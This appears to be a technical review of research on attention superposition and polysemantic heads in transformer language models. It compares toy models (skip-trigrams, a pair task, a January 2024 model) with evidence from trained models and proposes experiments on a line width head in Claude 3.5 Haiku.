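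Having so many heads to browse helps most with finding polysemantic heads, because you can examine them one at a time. A behaviour that exists only in a sum of heads is much harder to find this way, since a layer with 32 heads has 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three, and each group could combine its outputs in many ways. The weak activations in the Hebrew example would be even harder to spot, because HeadVis's cluster plots use only the token pairs for which a head writes most.

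Starting from a pair of tokens might work better than starting from a head. Anthropic's internal version of HeadVis can rank every head by how strongly it attends between two chosen tokens. Luger and colleagues used this ranking to find the earlier head behind the Zambian example. A researcher could look for token pairs that several heads in one layer attend between for no obvious reason, then study the sum of those heads' outputs. The open-source version released in May lacks this ranking function, so outside researchers would have to build it first.

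## Checking the toy models' assumptions against trained heads

Each of the three toy models makes assumptions about what a feature consists of, how much it moves and what determines where a head attends. These assumptions don't concern how heads share behaviours, so researchers can check them in trained models without first finding a case of superposition. If one is wrong for real heads, the toy model's heads may still share behaviours, but perhaps for reasons that don't apply to real ones.

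### Does each "where" rule have its own "what" rule?

An attentional feature pairs a rule for where to attend with a rule for what to move. The January 2024 model makes this pairing especially strict, because a single number sets a feature's share of both a head's attention pattern and its OV matrix. A real layer might instead have one set of attention patterns and a separate set of things to move, and combine them freely.

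In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues compared their multi-token transcoders, which learn the two rules together, with alternatives that don't. They first took features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder and moved each one through whichever head moved it most in a given text. Neither method had a clear advantage in this comparison, since the autoencoder's features were limited to one head but could switch heads from text to text, which transcoder features can't do. The transcoder features looked somewhat cleaner.

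For the second comparison, Jermyn and colleagues trained an encoder only to reconstruct its input, and a separate decoder to move the resulting features through one head each. The attention task therefore did not influence which features the encoder learned. This model did somewhat better than a normal one-head transcoder when very few features were active and the error was high. Everywhere else it did about as well or substantially worse, and its features were much harder to interpret. Many attended very broadly or had several meanings. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the two rules are probably coupled.

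The result shows that the features that best describe a token are not the ones that best describe what attention moves from it. But it doesn't establish a one-to-one match between "where" and "what", since an encoder trained for a task usually beats one trained for something else. A useful control would be an encoder trained on a different layer's attention. If it did nearly as well, the advantage would come from training on attention in general, not from particular pairings of "where" and "what".

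Individual heads seem to be arranged more loosely, with several rules for where to attend sharing one rule for what information to move. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current token and one at the source. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The heads that bring back "Sally" seemed to combine two rules, one for names in general and another for names of aunts and uncles, and they copy the name in either case. Very different features can make the answer selection head attend, but it also copies whatever it finds.

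In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the key pieces for "it" and "there" mostly occur with the same value pieces, but one value piece tends to occur only with the "there" key. So the two rules are related but don't come in fixed pairs. The January model assumes that a feature has the same share of a head's attention as of its OV circuit, but nobody has measured whether this is true.

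### How much does a feature move?

A skip-trigram needs to write in only one direction, while induction needs to write in many. Jermyn and colleagues thought real features might divide the same way, into many narrow ones and a few broad ones.

Each transcoder feature writes in one direction, so a broad behaviour should appear as a group of features with the same head loadings. They looked for such groups with k-means clustering, which sorts points into k groups around k centres, using values of k across many orders of magnitude. The cluster sizes followed a power law, with the number of clusters falling smoothly as size increased. If the features had formed two families, there would have been a gap between many small clusters and a few large ones. They found the same distribution with an autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers, and concluded that features probably form a continuum.

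Many of the clusters made sense. One seemed to track where the current token is in a sentence, another to predict delimiters, and a third to do induction in code.

But the size of a cluster isn't necessarily the number of dimensions that one behaviour uses. Features with the same head loadings share a mixture of attention patterns, but their encoders can select different source tokens. If the line width head shared none of its behaviours with other heads, features for years, split words and line breaks would all load on this head alone, and k-means would put them in one cluster, as if they were one behaviour with at least three dimensions. Cluster sizes also depend on how finely the transcoder splits its features. The power law is decent evidence against two tidy families, but it doesn't show how many dimensions the features need. Luger and colleagues think most may need two to six dimensions,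 or some may need nearly all the dimensions of a head.

The January model's five OV matrices were all generated by the same random procedure, and its results could change if the features differed in width, meaning the number of dimensions each writes to. If one feature wrote to ten times as many dimensions as the others, dropping it would increase the error by about ten times as much as dropping one of the others. Training would probably give that feature its own head and leave the other four to share the remaining capacity.

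### Can simple pieces explain where a head attends?

In the skip-trigram and pair tasks, every token has its own dimension, so a head can have a separate score for each pair of tokens. A trained head has to compute its scores from the many features in each token's vector. This computation is often the part we most want to understand. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, the interesting step is choosing which answer to attend to.

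Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain attention scores with a method they call QK diagonalization. It passes a head's query vectors through one encoder and its key vectors through another, then approximates the score between positions i and j as:

```
score_ij  ≈  Σ_f  a_f(i) · b_f(j)
```

Here a_f(i) is the activity of query feature f at the current token, and b_f(j) is the activity of key feature f at the source. Each query feature interacts only with the key feature with the same number, so a table of all possible interactions would have entries only on the diagonal, hence the name. The method then applies softmax to the scores and compares the result with the head's real attention pattern.

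An attention score can always be described exactly with d_head terms, because it is the dot product of two vectors with d_head entries each. For a head of dimension 64, that description has 64 terms and explains nothing. A useful description needs far fewer active features. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to find one that also kept the normalised MSE to about 0.25 or less.

In almost every variation, roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, however many features were available. Many were easy to interpret and surprisingly specific, such as induction on surnames, on words for directions, or on syllables in words that start with C or K. Features outside this group were usually inactive when the method covered a single head. When it covered a whole layer, half of them raised the scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled out.

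The training may have been at fault, but Jermyn et al. suspected that a reasonable number of one-dimensional features can't reproduce attention patterns, so they moved on to features with several dimensions. The trouble that He et al. had with narrow QK circuits supports the same suspicion.

The strict pairing may also have contributed to the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues also use one-dimensional pieces, but they let any query piece interact with any key piece. Query 316, for example, interacts with one key for recent tokens and another for punctuation. A diagonal method would need two copies of query 316, or a single feature that merges recent tokens with punctuation.

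Kamath and colleagues found a head pattern that needs at least two one-dimensional pieces. They changed the text to mention "Aunt Mary Sue" and later break off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The contributions to the attention score looked like this:

| Feature at the current token | Source feature: "token after Mary" | Source feature: "name of aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
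| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| "name of aunt or uncle" | weak | strong |

If a single piece produced this table, each entry would be the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The product of the two strong entries would then equal the product of the two weak ones, which is impossible. Two pieces are enough for this table, but Kamath and colleagues also saw several other kinds of interaction, including a general tendency to attend to names. Simple pieces can therefore explain part of one attention score, but reproducing a head's patterns across many texts is much harder.

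### Do heads use softmax to set priorities?

The pair task and the July 2023 skip-trigram algorithm both rely on competition between source tokens, where a head attends to one token if it is present and to another if it isn't.

Additive scores can produce such priorities. Suppose the heads in the "Aunt Sally" example gave every name 3 points, and the name of an aunt or uncle another 3. An aunt's name would then get about 20 times (e³) as much attention as a name without the extra points. In a text without aunts or uncles, the heads would attend to other names instead. Kamath and colleagues found the kinds of contribution this requires, but they didn't test whether the heads switch to other names. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the source side of the important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead.

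Kamath and colleagues also found two groups of heads that somewhat resemble the reversed preference orders of the pair task. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, as when the model is asked whether a banana is yellow. "Discordance heads" do so when the two don't match, as when the question says "red". The pair of features for banana and yellow raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second, and the pair for banana and red does the reverse. The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one at the current token, which switched attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

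The concordance and discordance heads only partly resemble the heads in the pair task. There, both heads support the correct answer, and you need both to identify it. The concordance heads write a signal that a statement is plausible, and the discordance heads write a signal that something is wrong, so each group can be understood alone. Their scores are opposite on whether two things match, not on which of several source tokens should get the most attention.

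Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at every source token, but still have to look for the important competition by hand.

One could use attention scores to search for two heads in a layer that rank the same source tokens in opposite orders. Under softmax, the ratio between two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so the scores show how a head ranks the tokens. One could then hide a head's top-ranked token and check whether the model uses the information the head retrieves from its second-ranked token to improve its prediction. A shift in attention alone proves nothing, because hiding the top token always sends the head's attention to the others.

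### Can one layer be studied alone?

All three toy models have a single layer, whereas trained models seem to represent some of the same attention information in several layers. Later layers can also compensate for changes to earlier ones. To change the model's behaviour in the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They think other heads start attending when the usual ones stop.

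Head removals are difficult to compare between toy and trained models. Removing a head from a one-layer model shows what that head contributed, but in a language model the effect also depends on how well later heads compensate. A behaviour shared between heads may therefore look less important than it is. Freezing the other heads' attention patterns would make the comparison fairer.

### A toy model that learns where to attend

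The January model is given its attention patterns. Franco and colleagues started from the 2022 model of neurons and added a head that has to learn where to attend. Each token is a sum of features in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. The model has to recover these features from each token while its head learns to match them in pairs.

Without the head, 20 features in ten dimensions formed ten opposite pairs, as in the 2022 model. Franco and colleagues then trained the head to detect one pair of features. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two features. When there were several pairs, the most important ones aligned with singular vectors first. The singular vectors generally moved before the features did.

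A theorem explains the case with one pair. Let x be the feature that the head looks for in the current token, and y its partner in the source token. If the features stay fixed and only the head learns, the best QK matrix is:

```
Ω  =  α · ( S_X⁻¹ · x ) · ( S_Y⁻¹ · y )^T
```

S_X and S_Y describe how the features are distributed over the dimensions on each side, and α is a constant. If the features cover all directions equally, both are multiples of the identity matrix. Ω is then proportional to x·yᵀ, and its singular vectors point exactly along x and y. If the coverage is uneven, the theorem limits the angle between a singular vector and its feature:

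| Largest deviation from even coverage, on both sides | Angle must be below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4° |
| 5% | 15° |
| 10% | 52° |

The guarantee weakens quickly, although the real angles may be much smaller. The theorem also covers only target attention that Franco and colleagues generate from a matrix of this same form. They prove that training recovers that matrix, and alignment then follows from even coverage. Another theorem gives conditions under which a second pair of features becomes perpendicular to the first. For more than two pairs, the evidence comes from experiments.

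In those experiments, the pairs aligned over a wide range of settings, but less reliably when features were rare. In a test with four pairs, all four aligned when each feature was present in 7.4% of tokens, but only two did at 3.8% and only one at 2%. Franco and colleagues attribute this to the model getting too few examples. The result matters because superposition is supposed to work best when features are rare.

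When a head was given more pairs than it had dimensions, most singular vectors still belonged to one pair each, but the least important pairs all shared the weakest one. Pairs that share a singular vector can produce false matches. For example, if one singular vector serves both "776 attends to 1" and "ability attends to interpret", the head will also attend from "ability" to "1".

In a language model, nobody knows the true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If singular vectors correspond to features, and only a few relevant features are present, then only a few singular vectors should contribute to an attention score:

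```
score  =  Σ_k  (r · u_k) · σ_k · (v_k · s)
```

Here r and s are the vectors of the current and source tokens, u_k and v_k are a pair of singular vectors, and σ_k is their singular value. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the average score of the other source tokens was subtracted first.

One study followed 12 heads in Pythia-160M through training, using a sentence about Simon and Andrew that the model should finish with "Andrew". The heads were already known to take part in this task. Their contributions became concentrated in a few singular vectors during training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed this concentration, so the matrices' low rank alone doesn't explain it. Typically, one to four of the 64 singular vectors were enough to reach the full relative score. Most of the heads tested in GPT-2 also needed only a few.

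That count can make a score look simpler than it is. Suppose four singular vectors contribute 6, 5, −4 and −3, for a total of 4. The first alone reaches the total, so the count is one, although the other three also matter. Franco and colleagues' separate measure of sparseness ignores signs, so it avoids this problem. It also improved during training.

These results are compatible with the failure of QK diagonalization. A few directions may explain why a head attends between two particular tokens, while another pair needs different directions. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce whole attention patterns on ordinary text with one set of features, whereas Franco and colleagues looked at selected token pairs in heads with known roles. Even then, some of those heads did not become very sparse.

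### How many pairs of features can one head check?

Franco and colleagues' model usually gave each pair its own direction, but in theory a head can check for many more pairs than it has dimensions. Start with features that point in random directions, and add one term to the QK matrix for each pair the head should recognise. The result will usually have too high a rank, so project one side onto d_head random directions and scale it up again. A pair that is present still scores about 1, but every other pair adds a small error:

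```
error from each absent pair    ≈   1 / √( d_model · d_head )
total error from n pairs       ≈   √( n / ( d_model · d_head ) )
```

For a residual stream of width 768 and a head of dimension 64, as in Pythia-160M, this gives:

| Pairs stored in the head | Error with 1 feature active per token | Error with 10 active per token |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

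A head could store hundreds or thousands of feature pairs if tokens had very few active features. With ten active features per token, however, 500 pairs already produce errors as large as the signal. Errors also grow if one feature belongs to many pairs. Softmax helps somewhat, because the right source token only has to score clearly higher than the others.

The calculation treats the errors as independent, which may be too optimistic. A trained head's weights are fixed, so the same combination of tokens will cause the same error every time, and errors from related features may add up. Training may also fail to find this arrangement. When Franco and colleagues' model ran out of dimensions, it crowded only the least important pairs onto one singular vector. But their default setting had each feature present about half the time, and the construction needs features to be much sparser than that.

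Adler extends this kind of analysis to multiple heads and argues for using many narrow ones. In Adler's experiments, the best number of heads grew in proportion to the number of tokens divided by the width of the residual stream.

In the main version of the model, the highest score from any head decides whether two tokens are related. This rule is essential because adding the scores would make many narrow heads equivalent to one wide head. It also means that no relation exists only in a sum of heads. Adler's analysis and Franco and colleagues' model are both about features that share one head, not features spread over several. They can explain why a head is polysemantic or makes false matches, but neither is a model of attention superposition.

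Adler suggests that a behaviour might spread across heads because storing important relations in more than one head could reduce noise, though that would be redundancy.

### How the three toy models compare

| Toy model | Assumption | Evidence from trained models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-trigrams | Each rule moves one dimension of information | Cluster sizes vary smoothly, with no separate family of narrow features | Probably true of some features only |
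| Skip-trigrams | One token pair accounts for each attention score | Several pairs of features contribute to the same score | Too simple |
| Skip-trigrams and pair task | Heads use softmax competition to set priorities | Some heads have suitable scores, but nobody has tested for a fallback | Open |
| Pair task | Two heads rank the same source tokens in opposite orders | Concordance and discordance heads have opposite scores, but separate jobs | No real example yet |
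| January 2024 model | A feature has the same share of a head's pattern and OV matrix | "Where" and "what" seem coupled, but nobody has measured the shares | Open |
| January 2024 model | Heads can mix ready-made patterns with negative weights | Heads compute their own patterns, and softmax weights are never negative | False for a single head |
| All three | One layer does the whole job | Layers seem to share information, and other heads can compensate | Doubtful |

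The pair task uses softmax, which is more realistic than the January model's ready-made patterns, but the January model is the only one of the three with a convincing shortage of heads. No model yet combines softmax with such a shortage.

### Starting from a real head

Luger and colleagues prefer to start with a real head or group of heads, write down what a model of it must reproduce, build the smallest model that does so, and then use that model to predict something new about the original.

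Adhikari has already built a very small model that does a simplified language-model task. Its two heads pick out the correct name through a sum and a difference. The remaining step would be to look for the same arrangement among the heads that do this task in GPT-2 Small.

The line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 would be a good place to try the whole procedure, because Luger and colleagues have already recorded much of what it does:

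| What the head does | What a small model needs |
|---|---|
| It has three behaviours, each starting from a different kind of current token | Three rules for where to attend |
| The behaviours form separate clusters in its queries, keys and outputs | Separate directions for each behaviour |
| For years and split words, the source is an earlier piece of the same item, usually the token just before | Information about position |
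| For line breaks, the source is an earlier line break, and the previous layer has counted the characters | A longer range, and character counts in the input |
| It attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986, but not 1987 to 1999 | Nothing yet, because this makes a good test |

Before building anything, researchers should also measure how often each behaviour occurs and whether other heads in the layer attend between the same tokens.

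If we ignore position for now, one head of dimension 4 is enough. Three dimensions detect the three kinds of match, and the fourth gives a constant score to a resting token, which adds nothing to the head's output. If a match scores 12, the resting token scores 8, and 100 other tokens each score 0, the head puts 98% of its attention on the match. Without a match, it puts 97% on the resting token.

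Many earlier toy models left out position, but even this simple head can't work properly without it. If a text contains two years, both earlier "1" tokens would score 12 from "776", and the head would divide its attention between them. A line break would also match itself.

Setting the weights by hand shows that such a head is possible, but not why training put these three behaviours together. If a model with three heads were trained on only these three behaviours, each might well get its own head. If so, researchers could keep the three heads and add other behaviours until training combined the original three in one head. This would show how many behaviours the three heads have to handle before the small model reproduces the real head.

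Training may have combined the head's three behaviours because they never compete for its attention at the same position. If so, behaviours that start from the same tokens should tend to end up in different heads. Researchers could check that prediction on other polysemantic heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

A second prediction concerns false matches, such as "ability" directly after "1" or "776" directly after "interpret". If each behaviour has its own direction, the head should largely ignore these pairs. If the behaviours share directions, as the least important pairs did in Franco and colleagues' crowded heads, the head should attend to at least one of them. Testing this needs only a few artificial sequences.

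The cut-off at 1986 is harder to explain. If another head handles the later years, its attention from the last three digits to the "1" should rise sharply between 1986 and 1987. Alternatively, the model may represent recent years differently, so that this head no longer responds to them. In that case, replacing the head's query vector for "990" with the one for "980" should restore its attention. A small model with either mechanism should reproduce the cut-off, and the corresponding test on the real heads would show whether that mechanism is the right one.

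The small model would also help with Luger and colleagues' proposal to split the real head into three copies, each with one behaviour. The copies don't necessarily add up to the original, because each has its own softmax and has to attend somewhere even when its behaviour doesn't apply. If the head writes a small vector b at tokens where none of its behaviours applies, the original adds b once there, while the three copies add it three times. The split works only if b is zero or something corrects for it.

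With this head, the result may well be a model of polysemanticity without superposition, which would still be useful as a control. Its builders would know that each behaviour belongs to one head, so they could train both kinds of multi-token transcoder on it. If the version with one head per feature still needed two to four times as many active features, the gap Jermyn and colleagues found in their 18-layer model would be much weaker evidence of superposition.
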